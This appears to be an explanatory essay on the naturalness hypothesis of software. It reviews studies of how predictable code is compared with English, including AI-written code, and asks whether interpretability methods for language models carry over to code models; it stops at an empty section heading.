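# The naturalness of software and whether interpretability methods for language models carry over to source code

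## The naturalness hypothesis and the methods for analysing language models

The naturalness hypothesis is the claim that human-written software resembles ordinary language in being a form of communication, with repetitive and predictable patterns that statistical models can exploit. Software engineering researchers proposed it in 2012, years before large language models began writing programs. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, and a code model is a language model trained wholly or largely on source code. Today's code models are built much like models of English, so researchers have tried to study them with the same tools from interpretability, the field that examines what goes on inside neural networks. Some of these researchers cite the naturalness hypothesis as a reason to expect the tools to work on code models.

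### What the hypothesis claims

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, took the idea from the history of natural language processing. For decades, researchers in that field worked from grammars, dictionaries and formal logic, and progress was slow. In the 1980s they turned to statistics drawn from corpora, which are large collections of real language use. Hindle and colleagues argued that this worked because everyday speech is much simpler than a language permits, and they hypothesised that the same is true of software. A programming language may be complex and powerful in theory, but the programs people write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", so a statistical model can capture their regularities and a programming tool can use them. Just as a listener who hears "Chancellor Angela" and then a burst of radio noise can supply "Merkel", a programmer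 who sees `for(i=0;i<10` can supply `;i++){`.

A language model in this sense assigns a probability to a whole program. It multiplies together the probability of each token (for now, each word or symbol) given the tokens before it:

p(a₁ a₂ … aₙ) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Hindle and colleagues estimated these probabilities with n-gram models, which use counts of how often a token follows a given sequence of a few tokens. Modern code models use a neural network instead of counts and draw on many more preceding tokens, but they still estimate a token's probability from its context.

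In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) stated the naturalness hypothesis in three parts: "Software is a form of human communication"; software corpora have statistical properties similar to those of natural-language corpora; and engineers can use these properties to build better software tools. These are different kinds of claim and need different kinds of evidence.

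Allamanis and colleagues trace the hypothesis's claim about communication to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who urged programmers to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". In support, they point out that developers prefer to write and read code in conventional, familiar forms because such code is easier to understand and maintain. In 2012, Hindle and colleagues made the first measurements for the claim about corpus statistics, using language models, and found that Java code was even more predictable than English. They also tested the claim about usefulness by building a code-completion tool that improved on the suggestions of Eclipse, a widely used programming environment.

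Allamanis and colleagues connect the parts of the hypothesis causally (because coding is communication, one might expect rich patterns), but repetition can also occur without communication. A log file that a machine produces is highly repetitive although nobody composed it for a reader. The original hypothesis also relied less on communication than the later one. The 2012 paper derived repetition from the constraints and limitations of people at work. The same team explicitly presented programming as an act of communication only in a later version of *On the Naturalness of Software*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. There they also said they believed the repetition exists in grammar and meaning as well as in words, which counting short token sequences cannot establish. In all these versions, "useful" means useful for software engineering, and none of them makes a claim about the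 inside of a model.

Hindle and colleagues called code "natural" because it is a product of human effort, even though it is written in artificial languages such as C or Java. They did not mean that programming languages are natural languages, and Allamanis and colleagues list many ways in which they are not. A few people design a programming language, while English develops through use. A new release of a programming language can immediately break old programs. A compiler needs a text with one meaning, whereas human readers cope with ambiguity and mistakes.

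If "natural" means written by humans, the original claim does not cover model-generated code, and researchers now treat the naturalness of such code as an open question. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses the statistical measure to compare human-written with AI-generated code. It also notes two refinements since 2012: later work stressed how local the regularities of software are, and showed that the measurements depend on how code is split into tokens.

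### One function as text, tree and process

A short Python function is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It counts the positive numbers in a list.

```python
def count_positive(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0: count = count + 1
    return count
```

Python's *lexical analysis* rules, which officially define how the language divides up its text, split this function into 26 words and symbols, plus markers for line ends and indentation. The words `def`, `for`, `in`, `if` and `return` are keywords, whose meaning the language fixes. The names `count_positive`, `numbers`, `count` and `n` are identifiers, which the programmer chose. The rest are literals such as `0`, operators such as `>`, and delimiters such as the parentheses. Identifiers make up 9 of the 26 words and symbols, and 50 of the 78 characters, not counting spaces. That share of characters is close to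 the figure of almost 70% that Allamanis and colleagues report for code in general.

A code model divides the same text differently. Its tokens are usually subwords, and its tokenizer (the program that splits the text) usually relies on a variant of byte-pair encoding, as *From Where Words Come* (2026) explains. This method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token to compress text. It does not use Python's grammar, so it might split `count_positive` into two or three tokens and fuse `):` into one. Such mismatches are common. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) checked six programming languages and found that punctuation fell in the middle of a longer token at least half the time with every tokenizer tested except that of Gemma, a Google model family, where the rate was about 17%. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote programs in ways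 that changed the tokens but not the behaviour, and all nine code models in the study were sensitive to the change. Because an identifier may be split into several tokens, researchers must choose which ones to examine before they can study what a model represents about it.

Python itself goes on to parse the function into an abstract syntax tree, or AST, which records what contains what:

```text
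function count_positive, parameter numbers
├── assign 0 to count
├── for each n in numbers
│   └── if n > 0
│       └── assign count + 1 to count
└── return count
```

The tree omits the colons and parentheses because its shape shows the structure they marked. Sentences have parse trees too, but according to Allamanis and colleagues, those of functions are usually much deeper and contain more repetition.

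Other structure is visible only when one considers how the program runs. Control flow is the order in which the steps can execute. Here the loop returns to line 3 for every number, and the test in line 4 determines whether the addition happens. Data flow is the path values take from where the program sets them to where it uses them. The `count` in the last line gets its value from line 2 if the list holds no positive number, and otherwise from line 4. Allamanis and colleagues find only weak analogues of control flow and data flow in ordinary text.

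Replacing `count` with `x` in all four places where it stands alone does not change what the function does. This is consistent renaming, the most common example of a semantics-preserving change, an edit that leaves a program's behaviour as it was. (The new name must not clash with one already in use.) Renaming the variable `average` would also preserve the behaviour, but it would mislead a human reader. Changing `>` to `<` leaves every name in place but makes the function count negative numbers. Allamanis and colleagues describe code as having two channels, one to people and one to machines. An experimenter can alter either while holding the other fixed, which is hard to do with an English sentence.

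### How a transformer processes the function

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Suppose that one has read the function as far as `return` and has to predict what follows. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that it holds for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

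h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Each layer takes the hidden state as input and adds its result to it, so the hidden state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

The attention part moves information between positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head gives every available token an attention weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. At `return`, a head might put most of its weight on the earlier occurrences of `count`. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on earlier positions, while models that learn by filling in blanks can also use later ones. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It expands the hidden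 state into a wider list of numbers, sets many of them to zero or near it, and compresses the result back to the original size. Each entry in the wide list is a neuron.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at `return` into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A competent model will put `count` near the top. It may have repeated the name it saw most often, or it may have represented which variable holds the result of the loop, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical outputs can perform quite different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut.

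### Reading a model and intervening in it

The oldest methods observe a model without changing it. In attention analysis, for example, a researcher collects an attention head's weights over many inputs and looks for a pattern, such as whether a variable regularly attends to the place where the program last set it.

In probing, a researcher trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict a property, such as each token's depth in the AST, from the language model's hidden states. The researcher then tests the probe on programs that were not in its training data. If it does well, the hidden states contain enough information to recover the property.

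Other methods change something in the model and observe the result. In ablation, the researcher switches off an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer, often by setting its output to zero or to its average, and records what the model can no longer do.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. For example, suppose two prompts contain the function, one with `n > 0` and the other with `n < 0`, and the model has to give the result for the list 3, −1, −2. The correct answer is 1 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. If copying a hidden state from the second run into the first moves the model's answer from 1 towards 2, that state carried information about the comparison, and the model used it.

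Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. The vector is often the average hidden state over examples of one behaviour minus the average over examples of the opposite behaviour. Researchers then check whether adding a larger multiple of the vector produces more of the first behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders address a problem with neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands or even millions. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Finding features is again a form of observation, but researchers can then ablate them or steer the model with them.

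The distinction between the two groups matters because a property can be readable from a model that does not use it. For example, a probe may learn to tell, from the hidden states, which variable in a function accumulates a result. It may have learned only the spelling, since programmers tend to call such variables `count` or `total`. The information may also be real but left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. Or a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, together with a control task in which the same probe has to learn random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents that property. The control task guards against an overly powerful probe, but it cannot show that the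 model uses what the probe found.

Attention weights have a similar weakness. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a vector it computes from that token, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its vector is small. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

Correlational evidence of this kind is still a good source of hypotheses, which interventions can then test. Amnesic probing, for example, removes from the hidden state the direction that a trained probe relied on, and measures whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, though the removal may also have damaged something else. Steering has the same problem, since adding one vector can shift several features at once.

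A null result is harder to interpret. Suppose two heads each copy the name `count` to the position after `return`, and either one is enough for the right prediction. Ablating one head doesn't change the prediction because the other still copies the name, so a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the ablated head plays no part.

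## How predictable code is compared with English

The most directly testable part of the naturalness hypothesis is its claim about corpus statistics. To test it, researchers train a language model on part of a corpus, measure how well it predicts the rest, and do the same with another kind of text. Code has usually been more predictable than English. The reason is harder to establish, because some of the predictability is trivial. For example, a Java programmer has to type an opening parenthesis after `if`, which isn't evidence of how programmers choose to write.

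### N-gram models and cross-entropy

An n-gram model simplifies prediction by ignoring all but the last few tokens. In a 4-gram model, the probability of a token depends only on the three before it:

p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) ≈ p(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₃ aᵢ₋₂ aᵢ₋₁)

The model estimates this probability by counting in a training corpus:

p(a₄ | a₁ a₂ a₃) = count(a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄) / count(a₁ a₂ a₃ followed by any token)

If the sequence `for ( i` occurs 1,000 times and is followed by `=` 900 times, the estimated probability of `=` after it is 0.9. A trigram model uses two tokens of context. A unigram model uses none, so its estimates reflect only how common each token is.

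Hindle and colleagues point out that a trigram model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 10¹² probabilities to estimate. Most three-token sequences never occur in the training corpus, so counting alone would give them a probability of zero. Smoothing methods therefore move a little probability from the sequences that do occur to those that don't.

Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts a text of n tokens that it has not seen:

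H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and converts it to bits. A probability of 1 costs 0 bits, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. Cross-entropy is the average cost. If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1, 1/4 and 1/2, they cost 1, 0, 2 and 1 bits, which makes 1 bit per token. (Without smoothing, a single "impossible" token would make the average infinite.)

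Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, expresses the same result as a number of choices. At 8 bits, the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and at 2 bits, among 4. Each additional bit doubles the perplexity, so a difference of 6 bits is a factor of 64.

Both measures depend on the model as well as the text. A better model gives a lower figure for the same text, and splitting the text into tokens differently also changes the figure. A comparison of code with English within one study can be fair, but comparing figures from different studies makes little sense.

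### The 2012 measurements

Hindle and colleagues used ten Java projects, including the search library Lucene and a version of Eclipse, each with between about 250,000 and 6.8 million tokens. Their English text totalled about 3.8 million tokens and combined the Brown corpus, a standard collection covering many topics, with books from Project Gutenberg. They removed the comments from the code and tried n-gram models from n = 1 to n = 10. For each figure, they used ten-fold cross-validation. They trained on nine tenths of the lines and tested on the remaining tenth, did this at ten places in the corpus, and averaged the results.

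Cross-entropy for English was about 10 bits per token with unigrams and under 8 with longer contexts. Java was lower throughout, and under 2 bits in some cases. The lowest values correspond to a perplexity of a little under 256 equally likely choices for English and fewer than 4 for Java. If every distinct token in a Java project were equally common, the cross-entropy would be between 13 and 17 bits. Both curves dropped quickly, then levelled off once the models used two or three tokens of context. Hindle and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that short stretches of Java contain as much usable repetition for a model as short stretches of English do.

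Hindle and colleagues also tested whether Java is predictable only because its syntax is so much simpler than that of English. They trained a trigram model on one project and measured its cross-entropy on the nine others. All ten projects share Java's grammar, so if the grammar were the source of the regularity, a model trained on one project should predict the others about as well. But every project was easier to predict with a model trained on that same project. They concluded that the regularity is "not an artifact of the programming language syntax". They found a similar pattern in 593 Ubuntu software packages, sorted into ten categories such as mail, graphics and web. Packages shared much more regularity within a category than across categories.

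This conclusion goes further than the test allows. Suppose that a model scores 3 bits on its own project and 5 bits on other Java projects, while English stands at 8 (these figures are made up). The 2 bits between the model's own project and the others come from the project's habits, but the 3 bits between the other projects and English could still come from semicolons and brackets. So the test shows that projects have regularities of their own on top of whatever Java imposes, but not how much Java imposes. English should give a similar result, with a model trained on one novelist predicting that novelist better than another. Hindle and colleagues also found that their completion tool suggested the right token about half the time even when that token was not a Java keyword. This makes it unlikely that the models had learned only keywords, but it doesn't compare code with English.

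### Taking the grammar out

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) tried to separate what grammar requires from what programmers choose. (Devanbu had also been on the 2012 team.) The study first widened the comparison to five programming languages (Java, C, Ruby, Clojure and Haskell) and three natural languages (English, German and Spanish). Each corpus had 12 to 20 million tokens. The study used trigram models and a small LSTM, a kind of neural network that can use much longer contexts. With every type of model, all five programming languages were more predictable than all three natural languages. Haskell, known for its concise code, came closest to English.

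To remove the effect of grammar, they deleted what linguists call closed-category words. In English, these are words such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions, which form a nearly fixed set. For code, Casalnuovo and colleagues counted keywords, operators and punctuation as closed. The words that remain carry the content. For the counting function from the previous section, they would be roughly these:

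```text
count_positive numbers count 0 n numbers n 0 count count 1 count
```

The gap in predictability between Java and English was wider for content words alone than for full text, at about 5.5 bits instead of 3 with trigram models and 6.6 instead of 4.3 with the neural network. Content words were harder to predict than full text in both languages, but the difference was greater for English. If grammar caused the gap, it should have been narrower for content words.

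Some of this may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They kept only the 75,000 most frequent tokens in a corpus and replaced the rest with one "unknown" token, which is easier to predict than the rare words it stands for. This hides more variety in code than in English, because programmers constantly invent names. The Ruby corpus had about 860,000 distinct tokens and the Java corpus 280,000, compared with 240,000 for English. The researchers also treated each quoted string as one token. When they left out strings and numbers, the gap shrank but was still larger than the gap in the full text. They also counted how often sequences recur, a measure that does not depend on the vocabulary limit. Single content words were about as repetitive in code as in English, but pairs and triples of them were more repetitive in code.

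Grammar also determines how the parts of a sentence or program fit together, and English leaves this ambiguous far more often than Java does. Casalnuovo and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the model received the grammatical structure along with the words. For English they used the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences whose parse trees linguists have corrected by hand, and for Java they used syntax trees with the missing punctuation restored. They wrote each tree as a sequence in which grammatical labels precede the words they apply to, and measured the entropy of the words alone. The table shows roughly how many bits more predictable Java was than English in each experiment.

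| Material that the model had to predict | N-gram model | Small LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, large corpora | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Content words only, large corpora | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Java and Penn Treebank text, without trees | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| The same text, with trees supplied | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Casalnuovo and colleagues conclude that syntax explains some but not all of the difference. With the neural network, about four fifths of the gap disappears once the model has the tree, and with a larger network about three quarters does. The remaining 0.8 bits is still substantial, since it means that English has about 1.7 times as many choices per token as code. But this remainder includes punctuation. With the larger network, 23% of the Java tokens had an entropy of zero, meaning the grammar fully determined them, and most of these were brackets and dots. For English the figure was under 5%. No experiment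 both supplied the trees and removed the punctuation, so we don't know how large the gap would be for the names and words that people choose.

Deleting the grammatical words widens the gap between code and English while supplying the grammar narrows it, probably because the two changes affect English in opposite ways. An English content word is hard to guess without the small words around it, and much easier to guess when a label gives its grammatical category, such as plural noun. In a Java syntax tree, a label marking the next token as a name does little to narrow down which name it will be.

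Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, also deleted the syntax tokens but got a different result. Code was still repetitive without them, though only slightly more so than English. An earlier manuscript of the study appears in Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018). In the thesis's Java corpus, syntax tokens accounted for 59% of all tokens, and 40% of all two-token sequences ended in a separator such as a bracket or semicolon. A completion tool built on such counts would therefore have a separator as its top suggestion 40% of the time, which would be of little use to programmers. The thesis reports that predictability without these tokens also fell in the other programming languages it covers, seven in all.

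The two groups deleted a similar share of Java (Casalnuovo and colleagues removed about 61% of the tokens), so the amount they removed can't explain why one found a gap of several bits and the other almost none. Two differences in method might explain it. Casalnuovo and colleagues compared medians, which describe a typical token and are barely affected by extreme ones. Cross-entropy is an average, so a newly invented name that takes 20 bits to encode counts in full, and code is full of such names. Casalnuovo and colleagues also replaced the rarest names with the "unknown" token, which removes many of those extreme cases. Either way, some repetition survives without the syntax, but how much compared with English remains in dispute.

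Rahman and colleagues found that code is about as predictable as English once one ignores the brackets. This weakens the well-known 2012 finding that code is far more regular than English. It weakens the naturalness hypothesis less, because that hypothesis, as Allamanis and colleagues later stated it, says that code has statistical properties *similar* to those of text. Code that is about as predictable as English fits that description better than code that is 64 times as predictable.

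### Which English to compare with

Hindle and colleagues compared individual Java projects with a mixture of English books. Rahman and colleagues object that a collection such as Gutenberg ranges from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde, while a Java project has one purpose and a small group of authors. They found that the English in technical discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was about as repetitive as code.

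Casalnuovo and colleagues had a theory that predicts this kind of result. Code takes effort to write and read, and mistakes in it can have serious consequences, so people may stick to forms that writer and reader already know. If so, English written under similar conditions should look more like code. They tested this on essays by learners of English, NASA directives, the federal laws in the US Code, and cooking recipes. They added Shakespeare and a set of science fiction novels because these are limited to one author or genre but aren't technical. The table shows the approximate differences measured with the neural network.

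| English corpus | Bits below the Brown corpus | Bits above Java |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction novels | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Shakespeare | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| NASA directives | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Learner essays on 20 questions | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Learner essays on about 1,000 topics | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| US Code | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Recipes | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The order is what the theory predicts, with the literary texts closest to general English and the laws and recipes closest to Java. The learner essays are perhaps the best evidence for the theory. The collection with many more topics was as predictable as the one with 20, so a narrow choice of subject can't fully explain their predictability. The recipes are less convincing evidence. They were the most predictable English, yet most people don't find recipes hard to read or write. A fixed format and a small stock of ingredients and verbs would explain their regularity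 just as well, and the same may be true of much code. Casalnuovo and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with the theory, since one can't tell from a corpus why its writers chose their words.

Together, the two studies suggest that much of the difference measured in 2012 is between specialised and general writing rather than between code and English as such. A project's source code, like a body of law or a technical forum, has a limited subject and a settled vocabulary.

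### Local repetition and bugs

Code also repeats itself in a way that English mostly does not. Tu and colleagues observed in 2014 that Java has strong local patterns, so that what a programmer has written in the last few hundred lines is a good guide to what comes next. An ordinary n-gram model, which counts over a whole corpus, misses this. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe the remedy, a cache model that mixes two estimates:

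p(token) = λ · p_corpus(token) + (1 − λ) · p_cache(token)

The corpus estimate comes from the usual counts, the cache estimate comes from counts over recent text only, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. In the counting function, `count` is a plausible guess after `return` mostly because it has just occurred several times. Casalnuovo and colleagues used a cache of 5,000 tokens, which made the programming languages about 1.2 to 2 bits more predictable. It didn't help with general English and helped only a little with German and Spanish. Among the specialised English texts, the improvement was more than 1 bit for the US Code, a little under half a bit for the NASA directives, and nothing for the recipes. The cache probably helps with programming languages because programmers coin names for a particular file and then reuse them within it, so a model can predict many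 names by copying recent ones.

These studies used models that are tiny by today's standards. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured the perplexity of 2,254 files in 14 programming languages under 18 large language models, including versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen. The files came from projects with GNU licences, which LLaMA's developers had excluded from their GitHub training data, so its models were less likely to have memorised them. Because raw perplexities are not comparable across models, Kotti and colleagues ranked the languages within each model. Java, Go, C# and PHP were the most predictable overall, and Shell was the least predictable under all 18 models. Predictability therefore still varies by programming language with far stronger models, and a single figure for "code" would obscure much of that variation. Comments, which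 are largely ordinary prose, made the files slightly harder to predict, with a median increase in perplexity of under 1% for every model.

Predictability is also somewhat related to correctness. As Kotti and colleagues report, Ray and colleagues found in 2016 that buggy code has higher entropy than other code, which suggests that unusual code deserves a closer look from reviewers. But the relationship seems weak and does not hold for every kind of author. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the 2026 comparison of human and AI-written code, correlates the predictability of a function's structure with the number of defects that automatic checkers flag in it, controlling for the function's length. In human code, less predictable functions had very slightly more defects, with a correlation of 0.05 or 0.06 in each of three languages. In Python code by two of the AI models, more predictable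 functions had more defects (correlations of −0.18 and −0.14), because the models' most predictable output was often boilerplate that repeated the same flaw, such as an unused parameter.

### Code written by language models

According to the original hypothesis, code is regular because people with limited time and attention write it. Code written by language models can help test that explanation because it has a different kind of author. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* uses 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C. Three models, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C), wrote their own versions of each function from its description and opening line. The researchers then trained separate n-gram models on the human code and on each AI model's code, again with ten-fold cross-validation.

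When the code was measured as written, AI-generated code was not always more predictable than human code. Human Python had a cross-entropy of 5.06 bits when the n-gram model was tested on held-out human code. DeepSeek-Coder's Python was more predictable, at 4.31 bits, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's was less predictable, at 5.26. In Java, code from all three AI models was more predictable than human code, which measured 4.33. In C, Qwen2.5-Coder's code and human code were nearly the same, at 4.59 and 4.61.

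The researchers then replaced every identifier and literal value with a placeholder for its role, so that `count = count + 1` becomes something like `VARIABLE = VARIABLE + NUMBER`. They left keywords, operators and punctuation unchanged. Human Python fell to about 0.95 bits, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.82, and DeepSeek-Coder to 0.75. With names replaced, human code was the least predictable in all three languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python had looked less predictable than human Python only because its names were more varied.

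For human-written Python, perplexity drops from about 33 choices per token to fewer than 2. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a handful of placeholders has replaced tens of thousands of names. Its size still shows that the bare structure of a program contains little uncertainty, and that much of the difficulty in predicting code lies in its names and values.

The researchers also tested each n-gram model on code from sources it was not trained on. Models trained on AI-written code predicted human code poorly. Their perplexity was between 96 and 143 in C, between 45 and 55 in Java, and just under 90 in Python, depending on which AI model wrote the training code. Models trained on human code reached about 24, 20 and 33 on other human code (converted from the cross-entropies above). They also predicted AI-written code fairly well, with a much smaller penalty for the mismatch. This suggests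 that AI-written code covers only part of the range of human code.

That reading needs some qualification, because the AI models' functions were only about half as long as the human ones. The n-gram models trained on them therefore had roughly half as much text to learn from, which alone would raise their perplexity on human code. The human code also came from contributors to some 34,000 repositories, while each set of AI code came from a single model. Code from many people is likely to be more varied than code from one source, and the 2012 cross-project test showed that code is much more predictable within one project. Comparing one AI model with one human team could give a different result.

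The AI models were also old by the time the study appeared. The researchers ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 (released by Anthropic in May 2026), on 600 of the harder tasks, and its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java. The entropy figures all come from the older models, so they don't show whether newer ones still write more uniform code than people do.

Even with these reservations, the results complicate the explanation in the original hypothesis. The language models in the 2026 study did not work under human limits and pressures, yet the structure of their code was even more repetitive than that of human code. This is probably because they learned from human code and tend to reproduce its most common patterns, so the results do not refute the hypothesis as a claim about where the regularity first came from. But low cross-entropy is then no sign of a human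 author, so support for the claim about communication has to come from other evidence, such as studies of how programmers choose names and how readers respond to them.

A growing share of the code in public repositories is written wholly or partly by AI models. Repeating the 2012 measurements on recent GitHub code would therefore measure a mixture of human and AI-generated code, and a lower cross-entropy than before might reflect patterns in the models' output without any change in how people write.

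## The argument from naturalness to interpretability methods

Some papers cite naturalness as grounds for studying code models with methods developed for models of English, even though measuring how predictable code is doesn't require looking inside a model. Their argument is short, sometimes a single sentence, and leaves out premises it needs.

### How papers make the argument

Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, make the argument most directly. Researchers working on English had found that attention weights alone can mislead and had devised a correction, which Saad and Sharma wanted to apply to CodeBERT, an early code model. They write that, given the naturalness of software, techniques that work on natural-language models "may also lend insight into source code models". They cite Hindle and colleagues for the naturalness hypothesis and offer no further argument.

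In *Exploring Software Naturalness through Neural Language Models*, Buratti, Pujar and colleagues (2020) state a stronger version of the naturalness hypothesis, that programming languages "can be understood through the same techniques used in natural language processing". The original hypothesis was only about repetition and its uses. Because the stronger version already includes the claim that techniques transfer, the argument becomes trivial, but measuring repetition in a corpus is no longer enough to establish the hypothesis.

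Their evidence came from C-BERT, a model they trained from scratch on C code from 100 popular GitHub repositories, with the comments removed. They then trained it further on two tasks. In the syntax task, it labelled each token with its role in the syntax tree, such as whether a `*` multiplies two numbers or looks up a value in memory. It labelled about 98% of tokens correctly in one project and 81% in another, while an older type of neural network reached at most 96% and 74%. In the security task, it had to identify vulnerable functions. The best version classified 66% of functions from both projects correctly, compared with 63% for a network that also received each program's structure as a graph.

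Buratti and colleagues conclude that their results support the naturalness hypothesis, so it may be possible to transfer "many recent advances in natural language understanding" to software. They mean better models and tools for programmers, not interpretability. They say the syntax task "directly probes" the model's understanding, but they fine-tuned the model's own weights on that task. The result therefore shows that C-BERT can learn to label syntax, but not whether its hidden states contained the information before fine-tuning.

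Applying the technique to code also required changes. The training code contained more than 4 million distinct C tokens, too many for a vocabulary, so Buratti and colleagues tried splitting the code into subwords or single characters. C-BERT learned by filling in hidden tokens, and they suspected that this was too easy with single characters, because a hidden letter often belonged to a variable name that appeared again nearby. This repetitiveness, which the naturalness hypothesis describes, led them to try hiding whole names. The change helped the character-based model find vulnerabilities but made it worse at labelling syntax.

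Other papers argue from precedent, and their arguments don't require code to have the statistics of English. *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) notes that probing is well established for natural language and almost absent for code, and *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) cites the insights from probing in language research. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that there are many programming languages, just as there are many natural ones, and that nobody had yet looked for neurons specific to a particular programming language.

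### The missing premises

Written out in full, the argument from naturalness might run as follows:

1. Human-written code has statistical regularities similar to those of ordinary text.
2. Models trained on data with similar regularities come to perform similar computations. (Unstated)
3. A certain method correctly explains what models of natural language compute.
4. The method works because of something that code models share with models of natural language. (Unstated)
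5. Therefore, the method will also correctly explain what code models compute.

The claim about the method's record on natural language is also open to doubt, since attention analysis was already disputed for English when researchers applied it to code. But even if a method had a perfect record on English, we would still need the two unstated premises to conclude anything about code from it.

### Similar text and similar computation

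N-gram predictability can't establish that two models compute in similar ways. Hindle and colleagues measured it with tables of counts, which have no layers, attention heads or hidden states. *CodeBERT-nt* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) instead measured naturalness by hiding one token at a time and checking how well CodeBERT predicted it. If a table of counts and a 12-layer transformer can both measure a file's predictability, the measurement doesn't show which kind of computation made the predictions.

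Even identical training data does not make two models alike in every respect. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model's mechanisms applies to another model. He tested a simple case, attention heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. He used Pythia, a family of English models, in four sizes with nine versions of each. All were trained on the same data, and the versions of one size differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The heads emerged at about the same time in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but the layers in which they formed varied considerably. (Trott identified them by their attention patterns and did not test what they contributed to the predictions.)

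"Similar computation" needs a definition. Trott lists five ways parts of two models can correspond: they may perform the same function, emerge at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, interact with other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. It is therefore much safer to claim that code models have some attention head that tracks the previous token than to claim that this head will be in layer 3.

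The premise is most plausible for mechanisms that deal directly with repetition. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation because they are closely tied to the task of predicting tokens, and they have turned up in models of many sizes. Code repeats recent names even more than English does, so code models should develop them too. The same reasoning supports expectations about data flow much less, because data flow has only weak analogues in ordinary text.

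A comparison between natural and programming languages shows how the premise can fail. Interpretability researchers have found that multilingual models often pass through English-like internal states even when neither the input nor the output is English. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states in multilingual code models to see whether any programming language plays a similar role. It finds that many languages can serve as a bridge for transfer between programming languages, with no single hub. Transfer from English to code is more concentrated, mainly in Ruby and Python. The researchers could run this kind of analysis on code, but the finding from natural language did not carry over.

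### What the methods depend on

The other unstated premise is that a method depends only on what the two kinds of model share. All the methods work on attention weights, neurons or hidden states, which every transformer has. But a researcher also has to decide which token to examine and what to look for there, and a choice that suits English may not suit code.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, ran into this when they studied the roles of variables, such as accumulating a total or keeping the best value found so far. In `count = count + 1`, the variable's name comes before the expression that shows what is happening to it, so a model that reads from left to right hasn't processed that expression when it reaches the name. The researchers compared original programs with versions edited to remove a variable's role, and checked whether a probe scored the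 original higher. At the variable's name, in one of the layers they examined, the probe was right only 50% to 59% of the time across five models, where guessing would give 50%. They then inserted an extra mention of the variable after the statement and trained a separate probe there, which was right 86% to 92% of the time. Probing only the original name could have suggested that the models barely represent these roles.

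The features that sparse autoencoders learn also depend on their training text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained them on the hidden states of two Gemma models processing medical questions and answers. These autoencoders captured about 15 to 20% more of the variation in the hidden states than general-purpose ones for the same models. Their features also matched clinical concepts more closely, while many features of the general-purpose autoencoder responded to common words such as "often". Similarly, an autoencoder trained mostly on English prose might miss features that matter for code, even if the code model has them.

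### Protein models

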